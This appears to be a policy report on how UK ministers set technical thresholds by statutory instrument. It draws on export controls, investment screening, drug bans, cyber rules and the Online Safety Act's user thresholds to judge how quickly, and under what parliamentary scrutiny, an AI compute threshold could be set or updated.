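A computer with 150 qubits and an error of 0.05% needs a licence, but one with 90 qubits and the same error does not. A threshold based only on the number of qubits would miss small, very accurate machines or cover large, unreliable ones, and AI compute thresholds have the same weakness.

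Under the regulations, a chip needs a licence if it can exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips and devices and has a "total processing performance" of at least 6,000. Total processing performance is the number of trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. In the regulations' example, a chip with two processors, each capable of 200 trillion 16-bit operations a second, scores 2 × 200 × 16 = 6,400. Nvidia's H100, which can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, scores about 15,800.

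The drafters also had to settle how exporters should calculate a chip's score. Exporters must use the highest speed the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, choose the bit length that gives the highest score, and ignore the extra speed some chips reach on data that is mostly zeros. An AI compute threshold would need similar rules, for example on whether failed training runs count towards the total.

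According to UK Parliament's *Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, the minister signed the regulations on 7 March 2024 and the department laid them on 11 March. The Export Control Joint Unit told exporters the next day in *NTE 2024/04* (2024). The Lords committee that examines the policy of SIs considered the regulations on 26 March and made no comment. The regulations took effect on 1 April, 21 days after laying, the minimum under the convention for negative SIs.

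Either House could have annulled the controls until 7 May, five weeks after they came into force. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments considered them on 8 May, the day after that deadline.

The Department for Business and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) says the department held no formal consultation because it considered the threat to national security significant and thought no other policy would achieve the same result. The department prepared no full impact assessment because it expected little effect on business overall, although it accepted that a small number of quantum companies would be affected more. Those companies had 20 days' official notice.

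The whole process took longer than the three weeks in Parliament. Some of the changes in the same SI came from international export control groups, including the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members had agreed them in December 2023. The quantum and chip controls came from a separate commitment the UK had made with "like-minded countries", which the department did not date. Negotiations between governments replaced a public policy stage and may have lasted much longer than the parliamentary stage.

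Ministers amend the 2008 Order regularly. A footnote to the 2024 regulations lists 14 earlier SIs, from 2010 to 2023, as relevant amendments, or about one a year. The 2024 regulations also corrected an oversight in a 2023 SI, which had deleted a control entry but left references to it in two other entries. Regular updates give ministers an early chance to correct such mistakes.

### Defining AI for investment screening

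The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets the government block or impose conditions on takeovers that could harm national security. Buyers must notify the government and get approval before taking control of a company that carries on certain activities in 17 sectors, including AI. A deal that goes ahead without approval is void. The Act lets ministers define these activities, and therefore who has to notify, by SI under the draft affirmative procedure.

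The government had announced in 2016 that it would update its screening powers, and it published proposals in 2017 and 2018. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Explanatory Memorandum to the National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021) describes the consultation on the sector definitions. UK Parliament's *National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities)* gives the later dates:

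- 11 November 2020 to 6 January 2021: the government consults on draft definitions and receives 94 formal responses.
- 2 March 2021: it publishes its reply, while the bill is still in the Lords.
- 6 September: the department lays the draft regulations.
- 14 and 15 September: the Lords committee on policy and the joint committee on legality consider them.
- 20 October: a Commons committee debates them together with a related draft on penalties.
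- 25 October: the Commons approves them.
- 1 November: peers debate them.
- 3 November: the Lords approves them.
- 10 November: the minister signs them.
- 4 January 2022: they take effect.

The process lasted 419 days from the start of the consultation. Policy work took 299 of those days, Parliament took 58, and the lead-in period after the final vote took 62. If both Houses had approved the draft on the day they received it, the process would still have taken nearly a year. Part of the policy stage was unavoidable, because ministers could not use the power until the Act had passed.

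Respondents to the consultation said that many of the definitions were too broad for buyers to tell whether they had to notify, so the department narrowed them before laying the draft. Exporters of quantum computers had no similar chance to comment in 2024.

The department said in 2021 that it would keep the list under review and amend it as technology changed. But ministers have not updated the regulations since they took effect in January 2022, before ChatGPT was released, according to the UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026).

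The review has been slow. The government called for evidence in late 2023 and replied in April 2024 (UK Government, *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, 2024). It published a statutory report in December 2024. It then consulted on new definitions for 12 weeks, from 22 July to 14 October 2025, and replied on 12 March 2026.

The UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2025) proposed to remove companies that only use off-the-shelf AI in their internal processes from the scope of the notification rules, and to add some development work, including work that creates or improves AI capabilities. Officials expected the changes to take up to 50 businesses out of scope and cut notifications by up to 10 a year.

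The government received 25 responses about the AI definition. Some respondents still thought it would cover routine, low-risk business, and some recommended a numerical threshold for computing power. The government agreed to exclude licensed third-party AI, routine business use and some kinds of modification and testing, but its list of revisions did not include a compute threshold. If ministers keep to that list, the UK will have revised a legal definition of AI by SI without using the compute threshold that the EU, South Korea, California and New York chose.

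Ministers said in March 2026 that they intended to lay the new SI later in the year, but it did not appear to have reached Parliament by early December. The 2021 definitions stay in force until the new SI takes effect, according to the UK Government's *Greater certainty for British businesses as national security investment rules refined*. If ministers laid the SI now and it took as long as the first one, the new definitions would apply from about April 2027, some 20 months after the consultation opened and more than three years after the call for evidence.

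### Temporary bans on new drugs

The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 sorts controlled drugs into classes A, B and C. Ministers normally add a drug by an order that both Houses have approved in draft. By about 2010 sellers were bringing out new substances faster than ministers could classify them, and in 2011 Parliament amended the Act to allow temporary class drug orders. These let the Home Secretary ban the supply, production and import of a substance after consulting the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, an expert body set up by the Act.

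This is a made affirmative power, and Parliament has 40 days to approve each order. Even with approval, an order expires after 12 months.

The first order temporarily banned methoxetamine, a substance similar to ketamine sold as "mexxy". The advisory council recommended the ban in late March 2012, and it took effect on 5 April, about two weeks later. Parliament voted on it afterwards. The ban would have ended in April 2013, but ministers replaced it with permanent control in class B on 26 February 2013.

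Several things that other ministers would need months to arrange were already in place. The Act set the test of harm, the advisory council existed and had members with the right knowledge, and the order only had to name a substance. Compliance was simple because a seller could obey the ban by ceasing to sell. An order made at the same speed could impose new duties on an AI developer immediately, but the developer would take far longer to comply because it would have to write safety plans, run tests and perhaps hire people.

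### Cyber security rules that ministers could not update

The Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018 require operators of essential services, such as energy, water and transport, and some digital companies to protect their systems and report serious incidents. Ministers made the Regulations by SI under the European Communities Act 1972, which let them put EU obligations into UK law. The UK repealed that Act as part of Brexit. The Regulations stayed in force, but ministers lost the power they would have used to amend them, so they could not add a sector or update a definition without a new Act.

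The UK government had reviewed the Regulations twice and found that they should cover more services (*Futureproofing*, 2025). In January 2022 it proposed to cover managed service providers, companies that run IT systems for other organisations, and that November it confirmed that it would. The bill to make the change came three years later, on 12 November 2025.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Memorandum* describes two cyber attacks that happened in the meantime, both in 2024. A ransomware attack on a supplier to the National Health Service led hospitals to postpone more than 11,000 appointments and procedures. Criminals also attacked a managed service provider that handled the armed forces' payroll. That attack exposed data on 27,000 people who were serving in the forces, including reservists, or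 had left them. The 2022 proposals would have covered this type of provider, although the department did not show that regulation would have prevented the attack. The department wrote the memorandum to persuade a Lords committee that ministers needed new powers.

The bill has moved slowly as well. MPs gave it a second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, on 6 January 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026). The parliamentary session ended before they had finished with it, and the government reintroduced the bill on 14 May, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). MPs debated its remaining stages on 16 June, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

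The only dates found for the Lords stages come from compliancehub.wiki (2026), a compliance guide, which lists the bill's arrival on 25 June, its second reading on 14 July and the start of committee stage on 1 September. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Lords would return to the bill on 7 December.

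The bill contains some details of the kind that ministers elsewhere set by SI. It would cover data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts where a company runs the centre only for itself, and organisations that remotely control at least 300 megawatts of electrical load in consumer appliances. Parliament has had to consider those figures in a bill because no minister has had the power to set them. The bill would let ministers make later changes by SI, but the government plans to consult before it first uses the new powers, and compliancehub.wiki expects practical effect only around 2028.

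The missing power explains only part of the delay. Ministers could have introduced a bill sooner, there was a general election in July 2024, and the bill does much more than add managed service providers. Even with a suitable power, ministers would still have had to draft the changes and get them approved. The rules defining the investment screening sectors took effect ten months after the government replied to the consultation. At that speed, the changes the government confirmed in November 2022 would have applied from about autumn 2023, before both attacks. This is only a rough guide, because ministers still haven't completed the investment screening update almost nine months after their 2026 reply.

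### The timelines side by side

The table treats the investment screening definitions as two entries, because making them and updating them have gone so differently.

| Rule | Policy work and consultation | Time in Parliament | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls, 2024 | No public stage; earlier talks between governments | 21 days before taking effect | 3 weeks from laying |
| Investment screening sectors, 2021 | 10 months | 58 days, then a 2-month lead-in | 14 months |
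| Update to those sectors | Over 2 years to the government's reply | Apparently not begun | About 3 years so far |
| Temporary ban on methoxetamine, 2012 | About 2 weeks from expert advice | Vote after the ban took effect | About 2 weeks |
| Changes to the NIS Regulations | Nearly 4 years from proposal to bill | Over a year so far, as a bill | Nearly 5 years so far |

Ministers had the necessary power in every case except the last, so having the power does not guarantee speed. The export lists and the investment screening sectors are both technical lists that ministers can change by SI. Ministers amend the export lists about once a year but have not yet amended the screening sectors.

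The difference probably has more to do with the government's routine than with the procedure. International groups agree changes to their common export lists, and the UK has committed to apply them, so officials receive a finished text and have a reason to put it into an SI promptly. No outside body does the technical work for investment screening, so officials have to start each review themselves and negotiate the wording with business. The draft affirmative procedure adds some weeks, but that cannot explain a gap of years.

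### "Within months, not years"

In early 2026, while still consulting on the policy, the government asked Parliament for a power to restrict children's access to online services by SI. It argued that the power would let it act on the consultation's results "within months, not years". England and Fox (2026) called this contrast overstated in *Last-minute powers and limited scrutiny*, a Hansard Society briefing. They accepted that a draft affirmative SI typically becomes law within weeks, but said a tightly focused bill could also pass in a few weeks, or even days.

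Both sides can find support in the record of how long Parliament takes.

| Measure | Time in Parliament |
|---|---|
| Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 | 1 day |
| Coronavirus Act 2020 | 6 days |
| Export control regulations 2024 | 21 days from laying to effect |
| Investment screening regulations 2021 | 58 days from laying to final approval |
| National Security and Investment Act 2021 | 169 days |
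| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Over a year, unfinished |

England and Fox are right that Parliament can pass a bill faster than it usually approves an SI. The Coronavirus Act passed quickly even though it was long. But ministers faced an emergency in both of the quick cases, and the opposition parties let the bills through fast. A bill to raise an AI threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations would be short enough, but it would rarely be as urgent. MPs and peers could also try to amend it to cover other AI questions, which they cannot do with an SI.

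The greater delay comes before a bill reaches Parliament. Every government has more bills than it can fit into a session, and a minor technical update seldom has priority. Three years passed between the government's decision on the NIS changes and the bill, far longer than any difference between the two parliamentary procedures. A delegated power removes that wait, which is the best argument for the government's phrase. England and Fox suggested that ministers could instead promise to introduce a bill as a priority once a consultation ended, or put themselves under a legal duty to do so. Either would shorten the wait, but a later government could break the promise or ask Parliament to repeal the duty.

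The comparison also leaves out the time officials would need, with either an Act or an SI, to choose a number, consult on it and let companies prepare. In the investment screening case, these steps accounted for 86% of the 419 days. England and Fox add that a court challenge to an SI, or even the threat of one, can delay its implementation.

"Months, not years" is therefore a fair description of how fast an SI can change rules when a minister has the power and knows what to do with it. It was wrong for the first investment screening regulations, which took nearly 14 months from proposal to effect, and it is wrong by much more for their update. Even months may be too slow for AI. Over 14 months, frontier training runs would grow about sixfold at the rate Epoch AI estimates, and the length of software task that AI models can complete would grow about fourteenfold at the rate METR reported in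 November 2026. An AI threshold that took that long would be out of date on the day it took effect, unless officials had allowed for that growth when they chose the number.

### How long SIs take in general

Nobody appears to publish figures on how long SIs take from first proposal to legal effect. The general evidence, such as the Hansard Society's estimate of four to six weeks for a draft affirmative SI, covers only the parliamentary stage. The investment screening regulations took longer, at just over eight weeks, partly because Parliament was away for the autumn party conferences.

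Researchers could fill part of the gap by calculating the average time SIs spend in Parliament under each procedure. UK Parliament publishes the date of each step for individual SIs, including the export control and investment screening regulations. The policy stage would be harder to measure because departments describe it in prose, with varying detail, in their explanatory memoranda. The investment screening memorandum gives the dates of every consultation back to 2017, but the export control memorandum does not say when the government committed to the quantum and chip controls.

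The cases here are also not a random sample. Three concern national security or the security of essential services, where governments have unusually strong reasons to act, and the fourth is a power that Parliament designed for speed. An AI threshold that ministers justified on safety grounds might receive similar priority, while one that mainly affected which companies had to do more paperwork would probably go through the slower consultation and redrafting that the investment screening definitions have needed twice.

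## What happened when ministers set the user thresholds in the Online Safety Act?

Ministers set the thresholds at the figures the regulator recommended. They left out small websites that host dangerous material, although Parliament had changed the bill in 2023 so that ministers could include them. The House of Lords voted to regret that choice, but the regulations took effect unchanged three days later, 16 months after the Act passed.

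The user thresholds in the Online Safety Act 2023 are the closest UK precedent for an AI threshold set by statutory instrument. The Act places duties on search engines and on websites and apps where people see other users' posts. Some of the heaviest duties apply only above a technical threshold that ministers set. Ministers had to choose a measure to stand in for danger, as compute does in AI laws, and then choose a number.

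### Who decides what under Schedule 11

Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the Act, estimates that it covers up to 100,000 services. All of them must deal with illegal content, and those that children are likely to use must also protect children from harmful content. A few dozen services are in categories that carry extra duties. Every categorised service must publish transparency reports and have a policy on what it will tell the parents of a child who has died. Category 2A, for search engines, adds duties on fraudulent advertising and record-keeping. Category 1, for services that spread users' posts widely, adds the most duties. These services must let adults filter out some legal material, such as posts that encourage suicide, and offer them a way to verify their identity. They must also keep to their own published terms and protect journalism.

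The Act itself contains no user numbers. Schedule 11 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) sets out how ministers arrive at them:

1. Within six months of Royal Assent, Ofcom researches how "easily, quickly and widely" users' content spreads on different services, and how many users and which features those services have.
2. Ofcom advises the minister on the thresholds and publishes its advice.
3. The minister makes the regulations as soon as reasonably practicable.
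4. If the regulations differ from the advice in any material way, the minister must publish an explanation by the time of signing.

A minister can reject Ofcom's advice but has to explain the decision only in that case, so accepting the advice is easier.

Changing the thresholds later also starts with Ofcom. The minister can ask for new research, giving reasons, but Ofcom decides how detailed the research should be and the Schedule sets no deadline. The minister must then explain any departure from the new advice, including a decision not to make a change Ofcom has recommended. A minister therefore could not lower a threshold from 7 million users to 6 million just by signing an SI, as ministers can when changing the export control lists.

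Parliament has a smaller role after the first use of the power. Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, the Conservative minister who took the bill through the Lords, accepted a committee's recommendation that both Houses should have to approve the first Category 1 thresholds. Later changes use the negative procedure. The government wanted to keep the rules "agile" and avoid delays from parliamentary scheduling, according to the debate republished by Parallel Parliament (2023).

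### The thresholds

*The Online Safety Act 2023 (Category 1...) Regulations 2025* set thresholds that combine user numbers with service features. A service belongs to Category 1 if it meets the conditions in either of the first two rows below.

| Category | Average monthly UK users | What else the service must have |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 34 million | A content recommender system |
| 1 | More than 7 million | A content recommender system and a way to forward or share users' content within the service |
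| 2A (search engines) | More than 7 million | Nothing else, but single-topic search tools that rely on another company's system don't count |
| 2B | More than 3 million | Private direct messages between users |

A content recommender system is any algorithm that affects which posts by other users a person comes across. The average is the mean over the six months before the month in which Ofcom starts its assessment, so one viral month does not determine a service's category. A discussion forum with 8 million users that recommends posts but has no way to share them would be outside Category 1, but adding a share button would bring it in.

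### How "and" became "or"

Under the government's first draft of the bill, a service could enter Category 1 only if it met both a size condition and a features condition. Campaigners objected that this would leave out small forums devoted to suicide, self-harm or racial hatred. Baroness Morgan of Cotes, a former Conservative culture secretary, proposed changing "and" to "or" in Schedule 11. Carnegie UK, a charitable foundation, supported the amendment in *Bringing small high-harm platforms into the Online Safety Bill* because it would let Ofcom bring smaller sites into Category 1. The Lords passed the amendment on 19 July 2023 against the government's wishes, and ministers accepted it in September. Parkinson told peers that the minister would now be free to set a threshold based on user numbers, features or both.

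The amended Schedule still requires the regulations to include a condition about user numbers, but it lets ministers add an alternative that a service can meet without satisfying that condition. For example, the regulations could have put in Category 1 any service with more than 34 million users, and also any service that lets people livestream anonymously, even one with only 5,000 users. Ministers could not include a service just because it was dangerous, since it must meet at least one condition about user numbers or features.

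Ministers had also made a change to the bill that worked in the opposite direction. The bill originally required them to consider the risk of harm to adults when setting the Category 1 thresholds. After the government dropped most of the bill's rules on content that is legal but harmful to adults, it replaced that test with how "easily, quickly and widely" content spreads. The Act as passed therefore let ministers disregard size but required them to consider reach.

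### Where the numbers came from

Ofcom began its research in June 2023, before the bill had passed. Its call for evidence, *Categorisation* (2023), opened eight days before peers voted for Morgan's amendment. Ofcom sent its advice to ministers on 29 February 2024, well within the six months allowed, and published it on 25 March.

Ofcom's advice, *Categorisation* (2024), explains fairly fully how the regulator chose the features. Its staff found very little existing research on what makes content spread. They reviewed 69 features and identified six that help content to spread, along with recommender systems. From these they chose recommender systems and sharing within the service. They rejected livestreaming because it was uncommon in their sample and they found no specific evidence of its effect. But the sample consisted of 101 services that each reached at least 5% of the UK audience, so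 it could provide plenty of evidence about how content spreads on large platforms but almost none about small ones.

Ofcom found no research showing a point at which extra users make a marked difference to the spread of content. It assumed that content spreads further as the number of users grows. The user thresholds of 34 million, 7 million and 3 million are roughly 50%, 10% and 5% of the UK population. Ofcom described them as a regulatory judgement and thought the 12 to 16 services it expected in Category 1 were a suitably targeted group.

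The Conservative minister who received the advice wanted more. Michelle Donelan (2024), in *Letter from DSIT Secretary of State to Ofcom*, asked how the regulator had exercised its judgement and what testing it had done. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, replied three weeks later with the number of services that would meet the 7 million condition, including its feature requirements, if the number were lower. Dawes (2024) gave these estimates:

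| Minimum UK users | Services in Category 1 | Added by the lower number |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 6 or 7 million | 16 | None |
| 4 million | 18 | 2 |
| 3 million | 22 | 6 |
| 2 million | 25 | 9 |

Any threshold between 5 and 7 million users would have had the same effect, and even one of 2 million would have added only nine services. No plausible user threshold would have covered a suicide forum with a few thousand members, so the dispute was always about the metric rather than the number.

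In one paragraph, Ofcom's advice rejects thresholds based on features alone, because content on a service with fewer users spreads less quickly and less widely. That is true, but the question in the Act was about spread, so this conclusion was almost automatic. If Parliament had kept the earlier question about the risk of harm, Ofcom would have had to study small services and might have given different advice. An AI regulator asked which models use the most compute would have the same trouble advising on small but dangerous ones.

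### Why ministers followed the advice

Labour won the general election in July 2024, and the decision passed to Peter Kyle, the new Science Secretary. Labour had supported Morgan's amendment while in opposition. In September Kyle wrote to Ofcom about "small but risky" services, and Dawes (2024) agreed that the smallest services can pose a significant risk. On 16 December Kyle laid draft regulations that followed Ofcom's recommendations.

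In a written statement on the same day, Kyle (2024) said that any threshold should reflect the factors in the Act, rest on evidence and avoid unintended consequences. Defending the regulations in the Lords, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch said that officials had considered ways of including small, risky services but had not found a workable condition. A threshold based only on features, she said, could bring in hundreds of small, harmless services. Morgan and others had suggested categorising a service after a coroner or Ofcom linked it to a death, but ministers thought this would give an outside body a decision that the Act gave to the minister.

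Jones also doubted that Category 1 duties would do much good on the worst sites. A forum that exists to promote suicide will not ban such posts in its terms, so a duty to enforce those terms achieves nothing. Tools that filter out harmful posts help people who want to avoid them, but not people looking for them. This seems the best of the government's arguments, because Parliament designed many of the Category 1 duties with large commercial platforms in mind. Ministers added that small services still had to deal with illegal content and protect children, and that Ofcom had set up a taskforce for small services. Ofcom can fine a service up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to restrict access to it.

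Some of Kyle's reasons for following Ofcom's advice had little to do with the thresholds themselves. He wanted the Act working quickly, and choosing different thresholds would have meant gathering new evidence and defending a departure from that advice. According to DSIT's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Online Safety Act 2023 (Category 1...) Regulations 2025*, the Act did not require a consultation on the regulations. The memorandum instead cites Ofcom's call for evidence, which closed in September 2023, before anyone had proposed a number.

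### What MPs and peers objected to

A Commons committee debated the draft on 4 February 2025. Hansard's *Draft Online Safety Act 2023 (Category 1...) Regulations 2025* (2025) records that almost every backbencher who spoke criticised the draft. Kirsty Blackman, a Scottish National Party MP who had worked on the bill, wanted every service that lets children livestream in Category 1, because abusers use livestreams to obtain sexual images. She also thought a public list naming sites such as 4chan would alert parents and teachers to them. Another MP warned that a platform could delete some accounts to keep its six-month average user count below the threshold.

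Sir Jeremy Wright, a Conservative former Attorney General, argued that ministers were giving up a power they would later need. The Act's only powers to protect adults from legal but harmful material apply to Category 1 services, and people can move such material to small sites to escape regulation on large ones. He said charities including Samaritans, Mind and the Molly Rose Foundation shared the concern.

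The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that the Secretary of State "does not have the power to include them". Wright and Blackman pointed out that Schedule 11 requires ministers to "take into account" the likely effect of user numbers and features on the spread of content, which makes neither spread nor size the only consideration. Morgan's "or" would also have no purpose if every threshold needed a user number. Wright and Blackman's reading looks right. Clark accepted later in the debate that the minister could depart from Ofcom's advice, and promised a letter setting out the legal position. The whole House approved the draft on 12 February by 320 votes to 178, according to Beyond the Vote's *Draft Online Safety Act 2023 (Category 1...) Regulations 2025* (2025).

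Peers debated the regulations on 24 February, and the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023 (Category 1...) Regulations 2025* (2025) shows the government giving a different account. Baroness Penn, a Conservative, asked Jones whether ministers lacked the power to include small services, in which case the reviews they promised could not help, or had the power and had decided not to use it. Jones accepted that Morgan's amendment had made it possible to set thresholds without user numbers, but said that doing so was "not currently workable" and that following Ofcom's advice had been the Secretary of State's decision. A minister's letter after the debate to another critic, the crossbench peer Baroness Kidron, confirmed that Kyle had known he could depart from the advice and had explored other combinations (UK Government, 2025).

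Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed amending the motion to approve the draft so that it also expressed regret and called on the government to withdraw the draft. The Lords agreed to the amendment by 86 votes to 55, but the amended motion still approved the regulations. Kyle signed them two days later, and they took effect on 27 February.

The debates did not change the regulations, but they led the government to say openly that it had made a choice and to repeat that it would keep the thresholds under review. They also showed that the government had broken an understanding with Parliament. In 2023 Parkinson had undertaken to share draft SIs under the Act with the relevant select committees before laying them, where possible. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, a Labour peer who had led on the bill in opposition, said the committees had received only three days' notice. Jones offered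 to meet him.

Parliament had far more influence in 2023, when it could still change the bill's text. Even then, its amendment allowed ministers to cover small services but did not require them to. To guarantee that coverage, the amendment would have had to require the regulations to include at least one way into Category 1 that did not depend on user numbers.

### From the Act to the register

The regulations do not name any service, so Ofcom has to collect data from companies, decide which meet the thresholds and publish a register. When Ofcom gave its advice, it expected to publish the register by the end of 2024. By the time ministers laid the draft SI, the expected date had moved to summer 2025. *Ofcom publishes Register of Categorised Services* (Littlewood and Miah, 2026) gives the publication date as 10 July 2026.

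| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom finishes its research and advice | 26 October 2023 to 29 February 2024 | 126 |
| Ministers decide | To 16 December 2024 | 291 |
| Parliament considers the draft | To 24 February 2025 | 70 |
| Kyle signs the regulations and they take effect | To 27 February 2025 | 3 |
| Ofcom assesses services | To 10 July 2026 | 498 |

Parliament took up about 14% of the time between Royal Assent and the regulations taking effect, almost the same share as for the investment screening definitions. Ministers took more than twice as long to decide as Ofcom had spent on its research after the Act passed, although they ended up with Ofcom's numbers. The election explains part of that delay.

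The longest stage came after the SI was law. Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation* attributes the delay beyond summer 2025 to a legal challenge by the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia. After the challenge ended in August 2025, Ofcom adjusted its plans in light of the judgment, and in March 2026 it sent companies its provisional decisions for comment. Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom's roadmap for the Online Safety Act 2023* reported that Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle, told the regulator of her "deep disappointment" at the delays.

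Ofcom's *Register of categorised services* lists 11 services in Category 1, including Facebook, TikTok, Reddit, Roblox and WhatsApp. That is slightly fewer than Ofcom predicted in 2024. Category 2A has four entries and Category 2B has 24, among them Discord, Mumsnet and Pornhub. As critics of the thresholds had predicted, 4chan, 8chan and Telegram, which Clement-Jones had named as dangerous, are not on the register.

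In 2023 Clement-Jones warned that a size threshold would also cover large services with little risk, and peers repeated the point in 2025. This has not so far happened to Wikipedia, which Ofcom put on a separate list of "emerging" Category 1 services that have at least 75% of the required users. Being on that list brings no extra duties, but Wikipedia could still enter Category 1 if its readership rises.

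The register did not bring all the extra duties into effect. SCL's *Ofcom publishes rules for categorised services under Online Safety Act* (2026) reported in late July that Ofcom had only just published draft rules for Category 1 on matters such as news and journalism. Nearly three years after Royal Assent, the largest platforms knew they were above the threshold but did not yet know exactly what some of their duties would require.

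ChatGPT's search function falls into Category 2A because it has more than 7 million UK users and searches the web generally, though few people would have called it a search engine when Ofcom began its research. The regulations do not mention AI, and ministers did not need to amend them to cover the search function. However, Ofcom made no finding that the extra duties apply to the chatbot's other answers, and extending the Act to AI services more broadly depends on a separate power that ministers gained in 2026.

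## How much control does Parliament have over a statutory instrument?

Parliament can block most of the SIs laid before it, but it almost never does. The Commons last annulled one in 1979, and the Lords last stopped one in 2015. Committees and individual members have more influence before a vote, when the department can still change or withdraw the SI, but ministers decide how much notice to take of them. Parliament would probably give an SI that changed an AI threshold a legal check and a short debate, then approve the number the minister had chosen.

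### How often Parliament rejects an SI

In a 2014 count later used by the Lords Constitution Committee in its 2018 report on delegated powers, the Hansard Society found that Parliament had rejected 16 of more than 169,000 SIs since 1950, 11 in the Commons and five in the Lords. That is about 0.01%, but the total includes the many SIs that Parliament had no opportunity to reject. If only a third went through scrutiny, as in the years before 2015, the rate would be about 0.03%.

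The 2015 defeat came after that count. The table combines an official list in Hansard (2002) with a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Statutory Instruments* (2015) and Parallel Parliament's *Strathclyde Review Debate* (2016).

| Year | SI that the Lords stopped | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Sanctions on Southern Rhodesia | Affirmative |
| 2000 | Election expenses for the Greater London Authority | Affirmative |
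| 2000 | Election rules for the Greater London Authority | Negative |
| 2007 | Location of new casinos | Affirmative |
| 2012 | Legal aid | Affirmative |
| 2015 | Tax credits | Affirmative |

By convention, peers do not normally reject SIs. In the 2016 debate, one peer pointed out that 2015 was the only time they had stopped an SI the Commons had already approved.

The Commons figures are less certain. Fox and Fowler (2021), in *End-of-session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process*, counted six negative SIs that MPs had rejected since 1946, four of them in 1951, one in 1953 and one in 1979. The official list in Hansard omits the 1951 cases and includes others from 1970, 1975 and 1977, with a warning that it may be incomplete. The government itself sought some of the rejections on that list. In 1975 ministers twice asked MPs to annul an SI, and in 1969 they moved that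 the House should not approve four draft orders on parliamentary constituencies.

In 1979 the opposition won a vote to annul an order that had ended a price cap on paraffin. MPs last refused to approve an affirmative SI in 1978. They also voted down a proposed railway in 1996, but under a special procedure for transport schemes.

The Commons last annulled an SI in 1979, according to UK Parliament's *Negative procedure*, a guide for MPs, and the Lords last rejected a negative SI in 2000, according to the Institute for Government. Both dates still appear to stand. In Parliament's database of SIs, the list for UK Parliament's *Instrument rejected (House of Commons)* had no entries in March 2026. By 25 November 2026 the Commons had considered 2,140 motions to approve affirmative SIs, according to UK Parliament's *Question on motion to approve the instrument put (House of Commons)*.

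As far as the records show, every attempt in the Lords to block an SI since 2015 has failed. Peers rejected nine motions to stop draft affirmative SIs between December 2018 and July 2025 (UK Parliament, *Motion to stop the instrument becoming law rejected (House of Lords)*) and five motions to annul negative SIs from 2019 to 2025 (UK Parliament, *Motion (prayer) to stop the instrument being law rejected (House of Lords)*). In February 2026 they rejected another attempt, against regulations on interference with key national infrastructure, by 295 votes to 62 (Church in Parliament, *Votes*, 2026).

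### The tax credits defeat of 2015

The last SI to fail was a set of draft regulations that would have changed the income thresholds and rates for tax credits, which topped up the incomes of low-paid workers and families with children. The government wanted the savings to help it keep a manifesto promise to cut the welfare budget.

Ministers had two constitutional arguments for peers to give way: the Commons has the final say on financial matters, and peers by convention do not block bills that carry out manifesto promises. Opponents could answer that the regulations were an SI, not a bill, and that the Act gave the Lords a vote on them. Peers voted to postpone considering the draft, rather than reject it, until ministers had obtained an independent analysis and drawn up a scheme of full transitional relief for the people affected. The government delayed the cuts and then abandoned them.

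By using an SI instead of a bill, ministers had saved time but given the Lords a veto.

The government then asked Lord Strathclyde, a former Conservative Leader of the Lords, to review the House's powers. Strathclyde (2015) recommended a new procedure under which the Lords could ask the Commons to think again, but MPs could then insist on the SI with a second vote. He thought peers should not let their House become "a highly politicised 'House of Opposition'".

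Two Lords committees disagreed with the plan. In *Delegated Legislation and Parliament* (2016), the House of Lords Constitution Committee accepted that delegated legislation had serious problems, but thought the government should have asked about the balance between Parliament and ministers rather than between the two Houses. The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee wanted the Lords to keep its power to reject SIs and use it only in exceptional circumstances. The law did not change, so the Lords still has that power.

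### Why MPs rarely get a vote on a negative SI

The government usually decides whether MPs debate a motion to annul a negative SI. In the 2019–21 session, ministers laid 904 made negative SIs. MPs tabled motions against 13 of them and debated eight. Five of those debates took place after the 40 days had passed, when a vote against the SI would no longer clearly have obliged the government to revoke it. Three of the five were in the last week of the session.

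Fox and Fowler argued that a late debate defeats the purpose of the 1946 Act, which gives either House 40 days to object. The Commons rule that puts government business first lets ministers schedule these debates promptly, so a delay is the government's choice.

Governments have often said they always find time to debate an SI when the Leader of the Opposition objects to it. In that session Keir Starmer, then Leader of the Opposition, tabled motions against 11 SIs, and MPs debated seven of them. The only other MP to secure a debate was Ian Blackford, who led the Scottish National Party at Westminster. According to the Commons guide, backbenchers' motions are unlikely to lead to a debate unless many other MPs sign them.

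The pattern is similar over a longer period. UK Parliament's *Motion (prayer) to stop the instrument being law tabled* lists 80 Commons motions to stop an instrument from July 2017 to June 2025. MPs voted down 12 of them, four on the same day in March 2018, according to UK Parliament's *Made negative Motion (prayer) to stop the instrument being law rejected*. The latest of the 12 concerned the 2024 regulations that cut winter fuel payments. Peers rejected a motion against the same regulations the next day.

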